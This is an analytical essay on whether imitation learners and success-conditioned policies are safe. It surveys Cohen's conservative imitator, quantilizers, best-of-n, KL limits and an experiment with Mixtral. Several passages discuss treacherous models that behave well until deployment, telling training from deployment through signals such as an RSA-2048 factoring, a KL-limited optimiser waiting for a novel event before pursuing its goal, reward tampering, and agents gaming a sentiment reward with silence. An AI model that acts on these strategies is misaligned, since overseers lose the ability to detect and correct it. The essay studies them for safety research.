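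One could train many networks from different random starting points and require them to agree. According to Demski, running 100 networks would take 100 times as much compute as running one. If each training run had an independent 10% chance of producing a safe network, ten runs would have a 65% chance of producing at least one, and 44 runs would have a 99% chance. But Demski expects the runs to succeed or fail almost entirely together, because our uncertainty is mostly about whether the training method is safe at all. Hubinger cited evidence that networks trained in the same way behave similarly, and that the differences shrink as networks grow. When Vlad Mikulik raised the same concern about shared errors, Cohen agreed and claimed to have solved the problem only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

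Christiano's estimate of the extra computation was far higher. Christiano argued that efficient algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so considering all the relevant ones would multiply the computation by the ratio of the weight on malign hypotheses to the weight on the true one. Christiano feared this ratio could be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Kosoy answered that an efficient algorithm can probably consider several plausible hypotheses, because a malign model must itself be an efficient algorithm that tracks both the truth and its own false prediction.

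Kosoy also suggested training a network to decide when to query, using artificial environments drawn at random from a prior that favours simplicity. A query would earn zero reward, and a prediction would earn a positive reward only if it did not overestimate the probability of any outcome by more than a small factor. This condition is close to the one-sided limit that the conservative imitator satisfies. If the real world is like one more draw from the same prior, a malign network cannot distinguish training from deployment. Testing it in n environments would then reduce its chance of failure in deployment to about 1/n.

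Hubinger did not believe that any competitive system could be kept so ignorant. A system that reads the internet can look for signs that training is over, such as news that someone has factored RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Designers cannot stage this event as a test unless they can factor the number. Kosoy replied that this objection is about realizability, because the real world then differs from the practice environments. Kosoy therefore considered realizability a bigger weakness of Cohen's result than the gap between Bayesian and deep learning. Hubinger agreed that the difficulty lies in realizability as Kosoy defined it, and seriously questioned whether the assumption could apply in practice.

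### The case that imitation is safe anyway

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, take a less mathematical approach. They examine and reject six arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction. An early version by Cohen won a $25,000 third prize, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

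In the preprint, Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would therefore imitate humans very poorly, but an advanced imitator will probably imitate them well. They conclude that anyone who predicts otherwise needs a careful argument for every step.

Cohen and Hutter think three of the six arguments confuse human competence with perfect competence. David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler description of someone's behaviour than "achieve this goal as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first. Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to explain all of its data, and that no human has ever taken over the world to make sure of achieving a goal. Gwern Branwen imagined in 2022 that a text imitator might treat its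 recent output as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author does not know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that author would produce the plot of a story rather than a working plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but point out that a planning subroutine only outputs a plan for whatever goal and actions it receives, and something else would have to carry the plan out.

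In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that the part of a predictor that decides what to think about has a goal, accurate prediction, and might seek control over humanity to get more resources for it. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part could model its actions as affecting only the computation up to the next prediction, or as affecting the whole Earth. Both models fit its experience equally well, because computers are built to keep a computation from affecting anything outside before it finishes. The first is simpler, since it needs no rule for how a choice inside the computer changes the world, so the predictor has no reason to look for ways to affect the world outside. This reply also partly addresses Kosoy's concern about physical side effects. It makes deliberate attacks that use them less likely but does not rule them out, because it assumes that no side effect has already revealed by accident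 that the computation can affect the outside world.

The remaining two arguments were central to the 2021 debate. In 2016, Christiano proposed that a predictor might give substantial weight to the hypothesis that its data come from intelligent beings in another universe. These beings broadcast imitations of many important and exploitable worlds, hoping that one matches the data of a predictor somewhere, and later insert errors that serve their interests. Cohen and Hutter answer that a simpler hypothesis leaves out the beings and draws the data directly from the same collection of worlds. Both hypotheses must specify which world it is and where in that world the data come from, so including the beings does not shorten that part of the description.

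If this is right, it supports Cohen's guess that treacherous models are longer than honest ones. But it depends on whether a direct description of "important and exploitable worlds" is shorter than a description of a simple universe in which beings evolve and work out for themselves which worlds matter. Cohen and Hutter believe the direct description is much shorter but do not calculate either length. Christiano's point that a short program can generate a long one also applies here.

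Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training could produce a planner that behaves well to avoid being changed, and acts on its real goal only after deployment. Cohen and Hutter note that the examples came from reinforcement learning, not imitation, and give two reasons why an imitator should be different. First, a planner inside an imitator has no need to believe that its world continues after the next adjustment of the network, so it has no reason to protect its future self. Second, it could not protect itself, because its only useful contribution during training is to pass on the output of whichever part of the network computes what a human would do. That requires no planning, so training should replace the planner with something simpler or more useful. They do not consider this conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

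When Grilo (2024) posted the preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett agreed with the conclusion but found the opening observation weak. Barnett argued that no human has controlled humanity because none has been able to, so history provides no evidence of what a human would do with that ability. Barnett expected imitators to be safe because they would not be vastly powerful, rather than because they would have human motives. Grilo answered that people usually gain power gradually and that few would want to acquire something like ten trillion dollars without broad consent. Barnett would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take the money, given the chance.

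The conservative imitator's guarantees avoid part of Barnett's objection. They limit how often the imitator causes any event that is rare when the demonstrator acts, whether the demonstrator is unwilling or unable to cause it. But this holds only if the imitator has only the demonstrator's position. If a company runs a million fast copies of the representative, the right comparison is with a million fast representatives, and nobody knows what they would do.

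Geoffrey Miller objected that some people want human extinction, or at least mass death, and that someone could train an imitator on them. Grilo replied that such groups probably could not afford the most powerful models, and cited a cost of $630 million for Google's Gemini. Grilo thus concedes that the safety of imitation depends on who is imitated, which the 2022 theorem also leaves open.

The preprint does not cite that theorem, and its argument does not need it. It assumes that advanced imitators will imitate well and concludes only that extinction is unlikely. But a learner can imitate very well on average and still risk a catastrophe that its demonstrator would never cause, and the theorem was meant to address this gap. The six rebuttals, if they succeed, make it more plausible that a workable α exists, since they suggest that malign models are rare and complicated. But they do not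 make it more likely that the list includes an exact model of the demonstrator.

Both results are about pure imitators. Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the leading language models are trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from an imitator. The theorem and the six rebuttals therefore don't apply to them directly.

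## Conditioning on success the demonstrator sometimes has

A perfect copy of the sales representative would lose as many contracts as she does. An imitator can do better if it is conditioned on success, which means it takes each action with the probability that action has in the demonstrator's histories that end in a chosen outcome, such as winning a million-dollar contract within the year. If she opens with a phone call in 10% of all years, but in 40% of the years when she wins such a contract, the conditioned policy opens with a call 40% of the time.

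The method is popular because it needs only a record of which attempts succeeded, and the training is ordinary imitation. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, points out that it goes by many names. Developers of language models sample many answers, keep the ones with high scores and train on those. Others train models on worked reasoning that led to a correct answer. Decision Transformers, a method for learning from recorded behaviour, learn to predict which action a demonstrator took given the total reward that followed. They are then given a high reward as input when choosing actions.

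### Dividing by the success rate

Let P(S) be the probability that the demonstrator succeeds and P(B) the probability that she causes some harm B. Among the successful histories, the share that contain the harm is

P(B given S) = P(B and S) / P(S) ≤ P(B) / P(S),

because the harm and the success cannot happen together more often than the harm happens at all. Conditioning therefore makes any event at most 1/P(S) times as likely.

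Suppose that a competitor would give a million-dollar contract to anyone who sent it the client list, and that the representative would send the list with probability one in a million. If she wins a big contract half the time, conditioning on success can at most double the probability of a leak. If she wins one only once in 1,000 tries, conditioning can raise that probability to at most one in 1,000. If she wins one only once in a million tries, the limit is 100%, so conditioning may produce a leak every time.

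Whether the harm reaches its limit depends on how much it helps. By Bayes' rule,

P(B given S) = P(B) × P(S given B) / P(S),

so the harm becomes more likely by the same factor by which it raises the chance of success. An insult to some unrelated client has no effect on the contract, so it stays as rare as before. A mistake that puts the buyer off becomes rarer. The leak wins the contract every time, so P(S given B) is 1 and its probability rises by the full factor. At a success rate of one in a million, the leak is her only route to a big contract. The danger therefore grows as the operators ask for rarer kinds of success, even if she is as careful as ever.

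A stricter limit on harm also limits success. If a policy makes no event more than c times as likely as the demonstrator does, it can succeed at most c times as often, because success is also an event. With c = 10, a policy imitating a representative who wins big contracts 0.1% of the time can win them at most 1% of the time. Certain success would require a factor of at least 1,000, which is exactly the factor conditioning needs. To do better, the designers would have to treat harms differently from successes, which requires specifying in advance which events are harmful.

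### Best-of-n selection and quantilizers

A common alternative is to draw n responses from a base policy, score them and use the best one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability of choosing each response when no two responses have the same score. For a given response, let F be the probability that a single draw scores no higher, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher with probability Fⁿ, and all score strictly lower with probability Gⁿ, so the response is chosen with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ. Since F − G is the response's probability under the base policy, and Fⁿ − Gⁿ is never more than n(F − G), no response becomes more than n times as likely. The same limit holds for a class of harmful responses, because one of them can be chosen only if it is among the n draws.

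This factor is much more informative than the KL divergence. Many papers had stated that the divergence of best-of-n from its base policy equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami and colleagues showed that this is only an upper limit. When the base policy picks between two responses by a coin toss, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.9 nats. A divergence of 5.9 nats alone would allow a one-in-a-million harm to happen up to 48% of the time, whereas the factor n limits it to 0.1%. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a family of divergences that runs from the KL divergence to the logarithm of the largest ratio between two distributions. For the latter, its bound tends to ln n, which again gives the factor n.

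Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, fix the factor directly. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines a q-quantilizer as a policy that ranks the base policy's actions by a score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, except possibly one on the borderline that gains less, and all other actions get probability zero. This amounts to conditioning on the action ranking in the top fraction q.

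These are the results for a single choice among complete plans, when the base policy succeeds with probability 0.1% and causes a certain harm with probability one in a million, and when the score is simply whether the plan succeeds:

| Method | Largest factor on any event | Success | Limit on the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on success | 1,000 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
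| 0.001-quantilizer | 1,000 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Best of 10 | 10 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 1% | 0.001% |

Taylor also proved that, for any non-negative cost function, the expected cost of using a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base policy. The forum post *When to use quantilization* explains that no other strategy achieves a higher score than quantilizing under the same cap on how much more likely any action may become. A strategy that exceeds the cap on some action risks all of the hidden cost being in that action.

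The guarantee fails if hidden effects can also be good. If one email in 100 does 100 units of hidden harm and another one in 100 does 100 units of hidden good, the demonstrator's expected net harm is zero. A 0.1-quantilizer that keeps the harmful emails and drops the good ones has an expected net harm of 10. Carey shows that if hidden good and hidden harm are both unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

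Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed score. Programs that maximised the score exploited the flaw every time. For example, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than these programs on all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot, at q = 0.01. On pinball, the one task that met the theorem's conditions, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations and matched the top fraction only approximately, and the theorem does not account for the error from either.

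The factor 1/q also assumes a single choice. A quantilizer that picks one plan for the whole year has a factor of 1/q, but one that picks each email separately multiplies the factors. With q = ½, 20 emails give a factor of about a million, so the bound no longer limits a one-in-a-million leak. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to repeated decisions by assuming that harms are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm. That assumption would be hard to defend for a sales representative, since one leak changes how much harm every later email can do.

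### Conditioning the conservative imitator

The guarantee for the conservative imitator has two parts, a limit on harm while the true model stays in the top set and a term α/w for the runs in which it drops out. If the operators keep only the imitator's successful runs, both parts grow:

P(B given S) ≤ (limit while the true model stays + α/w) / P(S),

where P(S) is now the imitator's own success rate. For events that the demonstrator never causes, the first part is zero, so the strongest guarantee of Cohen and colleagues becomes (α/w)/P(S).

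If α/w and the success rate are both one in 1,000, the guarantee no longer sets any limit. Restoring a 0.1% limit requires an α 1,000 times smaller, which makes s, the bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities, a billion times larger.

Conditioning on success may also select the runs in which the imitator lost the true model. Suppose the representative never leaks the list, and the imitator wins a big contract in one run in 10,000 while it has the true model. In one run in 1,000, it loses the true model and follows a rival model that leaks the list and wins the contract every time. Leaks then occur in 0.1% of all runs but in 91% of the successful ones. A malign model that could tell how the operators choose among runs would have a reason to make its own runs succeed.

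Conditioning on success is also difficult in practice. Whether an email leads to a contract depends on the clients, so the operators need either records of outcomes or a good model of the clients. And when the imitator queries the representative, she answers as she usually would, which differs from how she writes in the rare successful years.

### What success conditioning optimises

Russo asks what problem success conditioning solves, given that it estimates no values and does no explicit optimisation. Let π₀(a) be the demonstrator's probability of an action, Q(a) her chance of success after taking it, and V her chance of success before she chooses. Bayes' rule gives the conditioned policy:

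π₊(a) = π₀(a) × Q(a) / V.

An action that doubles the chance of success becomes twice as likely. Russo proves that this policy is the exact solution to a trust-region problem, which means finding the largest improvement within a limited distance of the old policy. The improvement is a first-order estimate, calculated in the situations that the old policy gets into. The distance is the χ² divergence,

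χ² = Σ π₀(a) × ( π₊(a)/π₀(a) − 1 )²,

averaged over the situations that come up in successful histories. The user does not choose the size of the region. It equals what Russo calls action-influence, the variance of Q(a)/V when the demonstrator chooses the action.

In every situation, the action-influence exactly equals both the χ² divergence between the two policies and the expected gain in the chance of success from one conditioned choice, as a fraction of V. Russo's example has two levers that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and a demonstrator who pulls each equally often. Conditioning changes the probabilities of pulling them to 49.5% and 50.5%, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. The relative gain, the divergence and the influence are all 0.0001. Always pulling the better lever would have gained 100 times as much. Russo concludes that when success conditioning fails,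 it does so by hardly changing the policy, and that anyone can detect this by comparing the two policies.

Bounding the χ² divergence also tightly limits rare actions. If the divergence is at most ε, an action that the demonstrator takes with probability δ can rise to a probability of at most about √(εδ). For δ = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 1, that is about 0.003%, while a KL limit of 1 nat allows 5.9%.

But the √δ limit protects against rare actions only when the action-influence ε is small. In success conditioning, ε varies and can be as large as 1/V − 1, so the region expands when success is rare. If the leak has probability one in a million and is the only action that ever succeeds, ε is about a million, √(εδ) is about 1, and the conditioned policy leaks every time.

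### Thresholds and harms outside the score

Many outcomes are a matter of degree, so users often set a threshold and count every result above it as a success. Russo tests this with 100 levers that pay between 0 and 1. One pays about 0.9 reliably. The other 99 average 0.5 but mostly pay close to 0 or 1. The demonstrator pulls all 100 equally often. With a threshold of 0.8, the reliable lever succeeds 92% of the time and the others about 30%, so conditioning on success raises its share of pulls from 1% to about 3%. Counting each result as a success with probability equal to its payment, which preserves the true objective, would raise the share only to 1.8%. But with a threshold of 0.99, the reliable lever succeeds 1.5% of the time and the others about 7%. Its share drops to about 0.2%, and the average payment is lower than before conditioning.

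Russo's formula for such cases multiplies two effects of using a threshold. The threshold helps by separating the actions more sharply, but it also ranks them differently from the true objective, which hurts.

The abstract makes the broad claim that exact success conditioning cannot "degrade performance or induce dangerous distribution shift". The first half is a theorem about the success rate, and the second describes a policy that does not shift toward actions that succeed less often. Neither covers a harm that does not count against success. If leaking the client list is the only way to get a contract, conditioning raises the success rate from one in a million to certainty, and the conditioned policy leaks the list every time, even though each of Russo's equalities holds. The theorem would cover the leak only if someone had thought of it and excluded it from the definition of success.

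The comparison of policies that Russo recommends is still useful for safety, though for a different reason. If conditioning changes the distribution over whole histories by a χ² divergence of 0.0001, the probability of a one-in-a-million harm can rise to at most about 11 in a million. A large change means that the success rate rose a lot, and a cautious operator should investigate how that happened.

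Real systems only approximate the conditioned policy. Russo bounds the resulting error in the success rate, and the proof also applies to any other event. In a deterministic environment, a learned policy whose average loss on the successful histories is 0.0002 nats above the minimum can differ from the exact policy by up to one percentage point in the probability of any event. The limit is tighter for events that are very rare under exact conditioning, but a leak with a one-in-a-billion chance under exact conditioning could still happen about 0.02% of the time, or 200,000 times as often.

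### Counting on luck

In some of the representative's winning years, she wrote a poor email and the client was in a generous mood. The conditioned policy copies the poor email but has no control over the client's mood. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can’t Count on Luck*, illustrate the problem with a gambling example. One action always pays 1, and another pays 1 half the time and loses 6 the other half. If both are equally common in the data, a third of the payments of 1 come from the gamble. A policy conditioned on a payment of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and earns −0.17 on average. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, in *Dichotomy of Control*, describe the same weakness in methods that condition on high rewards.

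The policy did better than choosing between the two actions at random, which earns −0.75, as Russo's theorem requires. But conditioning it on a payment of 1 did not make it earn 1. Paster and colleagues prove that a learner can reliably reach the outcomes it conditions on if those outcomes carry no information about the environment's random draws. They therefore condition on the average reward of a group of similar histories, in which good and bad luck cancel.

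The limit of 1/P(S) also fails when the environment involves chance, because it applies to the demonstrator's successful histories, and a policy that chooses its actions one at a time then can't reproduce those histories. Chance plays no part in the environment of a language model writing an answer, since each word it picks is added to the text, but it does for a representative writing to clients, whose replies are partly a matter of chance.

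Suppose she offers a free trial one time in 1,000, and half of the clients offered one accept it and sign. When a client declines, she can win the contract only by leaking the list, which she does one time in 1,000. Without a trial offer, she never wins. Her success rate is about one in 2,000, and 0.1% of her successes involve a leak. The conditioned policy always offers the trial, because every success begins with one. Half the clients still decline, and from that point every success involves a leak, so the policy leaks the list. The leak now happens half the time, a million times as often as before, although the factor 1/P(S) is only about 2,000.

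Each piece of bad luck makes success less likely, and the policy then conditions on success again. In the demonstrator's successful histories, the client usually accepted the trial and leaking the list never came up. The limit can therefore fail badly for desperate measures, which she would take only after an ordinary attempt had failed.

### Conditioning again and again

Developers often repeat the procedure by collecting new attempts from the conditioned policy, keeping the successes and training again. Russo left open what this repetition converges to. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that under mild conditions the success rate converges to the best that any policy can achieve using only actions that the first policy sometimes took. For a single decision, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best grows with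 ln(1/ε). For longer tasks in which later rewards count for less, it grows at most with a power of 1/ε, though that power can be very large. In Russo's example with two levers, the policy needs 230 rounds to reach the point where it pulls the better lever 99% of the time.

Brun and Sun suggest that the slowness can be an advantage, because the distribution of actions never changes drastically from one round to the next. But a rare harm can still become common over many rounds. Suppose the policy sends a single email, which wins the contract half the time if it is ordinary and every time if it leaks the list. The success rate starts at 50%, so no round can more than double the probability of any event. The probability of a leak starts at one in a million and almost doubles in every round. After 20 rounds, the policy leaks the list 51% of the time.

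Comparing successive policies would give little warning. The χ² divergence between them is 0.000001 in the first round and only about 0.001 after ten rounds. On Russo's reading, values this small would mean that the procedure is failing harmlessly, by barely changing the policy. An operator would have to compare the current policy with the original, particularly on rare actions.

A more careful demonstrator would only delay the outcome. In the bounds for a single decision, the number of rounds depends on the logarithm of the best action's initial probability. If the representative leaked the list with probability one in a billion instead of one in a million, the probability of a leak would take 30 rounds instead of 20 to pass 50%.

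This process has much in common with ordinary reinforcement learning. Russo shows that if the developers collect fresh attempts after every small training step, repeated success conditioning is the same as REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy in the direction that raises its success rate fastest.

Conditioning on success can make a policy less successful when it learns many tasks at once. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) study methods that label each attempt with whatever it happened to achieve and then imitate the attempts that carry the desired label. This first averages the behaviour for all the tasks and then favours the actions that suit each one. The averaging may lower performance by more than the second step raises it. Performance drops by 13% in their two-task example, and they prove that in some cases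 it keeps dropping with every repetition. With a single task there is no averaging, so improvement is guaranteed.

Exact conditioning never introduces an action that the first policy would never take, over any number of rounds. If the representative's probability of leaking the list is exactly zero, it stays at zero. But a policy learned from her emails by ordinary training usually gives some probability to emails she would never send, and if one of those is the surest way to win the contract, repeated conditioning will shift probability toward it.

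## Conditioning on outcomes the demonstrator never reaches

Suppose the operators ask the imitator for a billion-dollar contract. The sales representative would never win one, because her honest emails persuade nobody to sign and she never sends the dishonest ones that might. So her chance of success V is zero, as is her chance Q(a) after any action she might take, and the formula for the conditioned policy, π₀(a) × Q(a) / V, becomes zero divided by zero. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same fraction for results on a continuous scale. Its denominator is the probability density of the requested result, so the fraction is undefined wherever that density is zero.

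The representative never reaches such a contract, so nothing about her determines what she would do on the way to one, and the same is true of a perfect copy of her. But a learned imitator usually assigns the contract a small probability by mistake. Conditioning on the contract divides by that probability, so the imitator's behaviour then comes entirely from the mistake.

### How the true model loses its weight

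Conditioning a Bayesian imitator on an outcome S changes the weights of its models. Each model's weight is multiplied by the probability that the model gives to S, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1:

new weight of model i = wᵢ Pᵢ(S) / Σ wⱼ Pⱼ(S).

The imitator then averages the models' predictions, each conditioned on the success event S. A model that gives S zero probability is excluded from the average, however well it has predicted everything so far.

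Suppose the imitator has seen thousands of the representative's emails and has three models left. In one rival model, she would forge a client's signature if the contract were large enough. In the other, she would find a brilliant and honest sales pitch.

| Model | Weight before | Probability of the contract | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 99.99% | 0 | 0 |
| Forged signature | 0.01% | 1% | 99% |
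| Brilliant pitch | 0.0001% | 1% | 1% |

The conditioned imitator forges the signature 99% of the time, and the representative's own honesty has no effect on that rate. More demonstrations might not help. If they made forgery and the brilliant pitch each a thousand times less likely, the weights after conditioning would be the same, because only their ratio matters. If the brilliant pitch had started with the larger weight, the imitator would mostly have been honest.

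The true model loses its weight gradually as success becomes rarer. If the representative won such a contract one time in a billion, the true model would keep about 0.1% of the weight. It would keep half if she won one about once in a million tries, which is the rate the two rivals together predict.

By contrast, the conservative imitator never brings about something the representative never would, such as this billion-dollar contract, as long as the true model is in its top set. Where its models' predictions differ, it queries her. Operators who kept only the successful runs would therefore have none unless the true model had dropped out of the top set, so a successful run would be a sign that the imitator had failed.

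### What conditioning costs in nats

Conditioning on S removes the histories outside S and makes each remaining one 1/P(S) times as likely. This ratio is the same for all of them, so the KL divergence of the conditioned distribution from the original is exactly ln(1/P(S)). This is the smallest divergence that any distribution making S certain can have. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows a policy to always reach an outcome that the base policy reaches once in 22,026 tries, and a limit of 20 nats allows the same for an outcome reached once in 485 million.

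This connects conditioning to the usual way of training language models, which maximises reward minus a penalty for diverging from a base policy. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is β per nat of divergence. For a program that writes text by itself, the best policy multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β) and leaves the relative probabilities among successful texts unchanged. At β = 0.05, this factor is 485 million. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) accordingly counts this kind of training as a way of conditioning a model, alongside writing a prompt.

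If the base policy were the representative herself, no finite budget would allow the billion-dollar contract, since ln(1/0) is infinite. If it is the Bayesian imitator from the table, which gives the contract a probability of about one in a million, conditioning on the contract requires 13.8 nats.

### A limit measured from the imitator

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, which Cohen and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence, examines what happens when an optimiser has to stay close to an imitator of a trusted person rather than to the person.

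The first result is that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose a representative never leaks the client list, and an imitator leaks it 1% of the time. Her divergence from the imitator is 0.01 nats. An optimiser that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from her. If the optimiser is allowed to diverge from the imitator by 4.6 nats, it could leak the list every time.

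Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward, even if the base policy copies the trusted person perfectly. They don't conclude that another measure would be better than KL divergence. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which the base policy assigns zero probability, but a Bayesian imitator with a broad prior assigns zero probability to very few actions.

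### Waiting for something new

Theorem 1 in the same paper makes this precise for Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can run exactly. Its models are all the computer programs that can make predictions, and each extra bit of program length halves a model's prior weight.

Take any event E that has just happened for the first time, such as a client writing in Finnish, and any goal for the optimiser, such as the total commission. The theorem says that some policy scores as close to the maximum as one likes while diverging little from the imitator. The proof builds this policy as follows:

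1. Take any model of the representative and add a few lines of code, so that the new program predicts exactly what the old one does until E happens and then pursues the goal.
2. Let Δ be the number of bits this adds. It covers a description of E, a description of the goal, a number that tells the search when to stop, and a constant for the code that does the searching. The new program's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the old one's.
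3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio between their weights.
4. This holds for every model. When E happens, programs that now pursue the goal therefore have at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and the imitator gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the goal-seeking policy gives it.

The divergence of the goal-seeking policy from the imitator is therefore at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. (The paper's statement divides by log 2 where the proof multiplies by it. Dividing gives a looser limit if the logarithm is natural.) The policy adds no divergence while it copies the imitator, so it can wait until something new happens and then use the full Δ bits.

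Cohen and colleagues are most concerned about an agent that could get the highest reward only by taking control of how people reward it. Total reward is a very simple goal to describe, so a KL limit may not stop an agent that is capable enough to find this strategy, even if nobody in the training data would ever behave that way.

The limit applies to the total over the rest of the agent's life, not to each step. If the added code takes 1,000 bits, the switch adds at most 693 nats, which averages to about 0.0007 nats per email over a million emails. A penalty that looks strict for each email can therefore allow a complete change of behaviour. But the theorem does not show that a total of 10 nats would be enough for the switch, since that corresponds to only about 14 bits of added code. A tight enough limit on the lifetime total might still prevent it.

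The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data can help only by including more of the simple events, so that the simplest event yet to occur takes longer to describe. Proposition 2 shows that the complexity of this event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event "time step T arrives", which is as simple as the number T. There are always larger numbers with short descriptions, such as ten to the power of a trillion.

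This proof is a weaker practical warning than it sounds, because an agent with a limited lifetime will never reach most of those numbers. More relevant is the evidence that new situations keep arising in ordinary settings. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets but still encounter road conditions that no car has recorded.

### The teacher who stopped talking

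Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. In a written conversation, their agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. Mixtral was also the base policy for the teacher. After each student reply, a second program, DistilBERT, scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

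The usual method applies a fixed penalty per nat, but the researchers could not find a rate that worked. A low penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a rewarding strategy, and a high one kept it from learning anything. They instead built a network that could not exceed a set limit on total nats per episode, and raised this limit gradually during training. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it collected much less reward than the others.

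The agents learned to leave the teacher's lines empty, because the student's next line then tended to be empty too, and DistilBERT scored an empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Agents with a budget of 20 nats used much of it on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode and so earned more rewards. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change of spacing, and agents with that budget could not reliably keep the student silent, but they used nearly all of it to move the conversation toward silence.

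GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the one by the less optimised teacher, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points:

| Comparison | Less optimised teacher judged better | Less optimised teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
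| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The researchers also trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Even so, the teacher's share of empty lines stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

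They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". This is a guess about the data, but if it is right, the agents diverged from the people who wrote the training text by more than 10 nats, though they diverged from Mixtral by at most 10. Internet text also includes blank forms and damaged transcripts, where empty lines are common, so the high probability Mixtral gives to continued silence may be partly accurate.

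The experiment confirms that an optimiser can easily push an imitator into a simple pattern that suits its reward. The theorem also requires that policies with nearly maximal reward be simple because they are optimal, which the experiment does not test. The best policy for this reward is silence, which would be simple even if it were not optimal. The agent also had no unprecedented event to wait for, and Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian learner. Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theory directly. Their proposed remedy is to use the conservative imitator as the base policy, but they could not test it because nobody knows how to approximate that imitator efficiently.

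A KL penalty is still better than none for many purposes. *GUI-Libra* (2026) reports that agents trained to operate graphical interfaces settled too early on a narrow range of actions when a small penalty was removed. With the penalty, scores on recorded steps also predicted more reliably whether an agent would complete its tasks. These benefits concern ordinary performance and do not show that the penalty prevents rare harmful actions.

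### Results missing from the data

A milder form of the problem appeared earlier in return-conditioned learning, the method behind Decision Transformers, in which the user requests a high total reward, or return. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) proves that the method finds a nearly optimal policy if the environment is almost deterministic, the user knows which return to request, and that return has some positive probability c in the data. With a finite number of recordings, the paper's error bound grows in proportion to 1/c, and there is no guarantee when c is zero.

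High returns can be extremely rare even when every action they require is common. In one of their examples, the demonstrator first picks one of two routes. On the better route, each correct move earns 1 point, but the demonstrator makes it only 10% of the time. On the worse route, each correct move earns half a point, and the demonstrator makes it half the time. Any total that the worse route can reach is more likely to have come from that route, so requesting it favours the worse route. Only requests for more than half a point per step favour the better route. Over 20 steps, the probability of such a total is at most one in 10 billion, so the program would need around 10 billion recordings.

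Brandfonbrener and colleagues then simulated a point moving around a plane, with a reward at a central goal and an equal penalty in a surrounding "ring of fire". The recordings came from a random walk, which usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal even when it reached the goal. Almost no recording had a positive total reward, and the return-conditioned programs never learned to achieve one. They did much better when the reward rose steadily towards the goal. In theory, methods that estimate the value of individual steps avoid the problem, because they need recordings of each useful step but not of a whole successful attempt.

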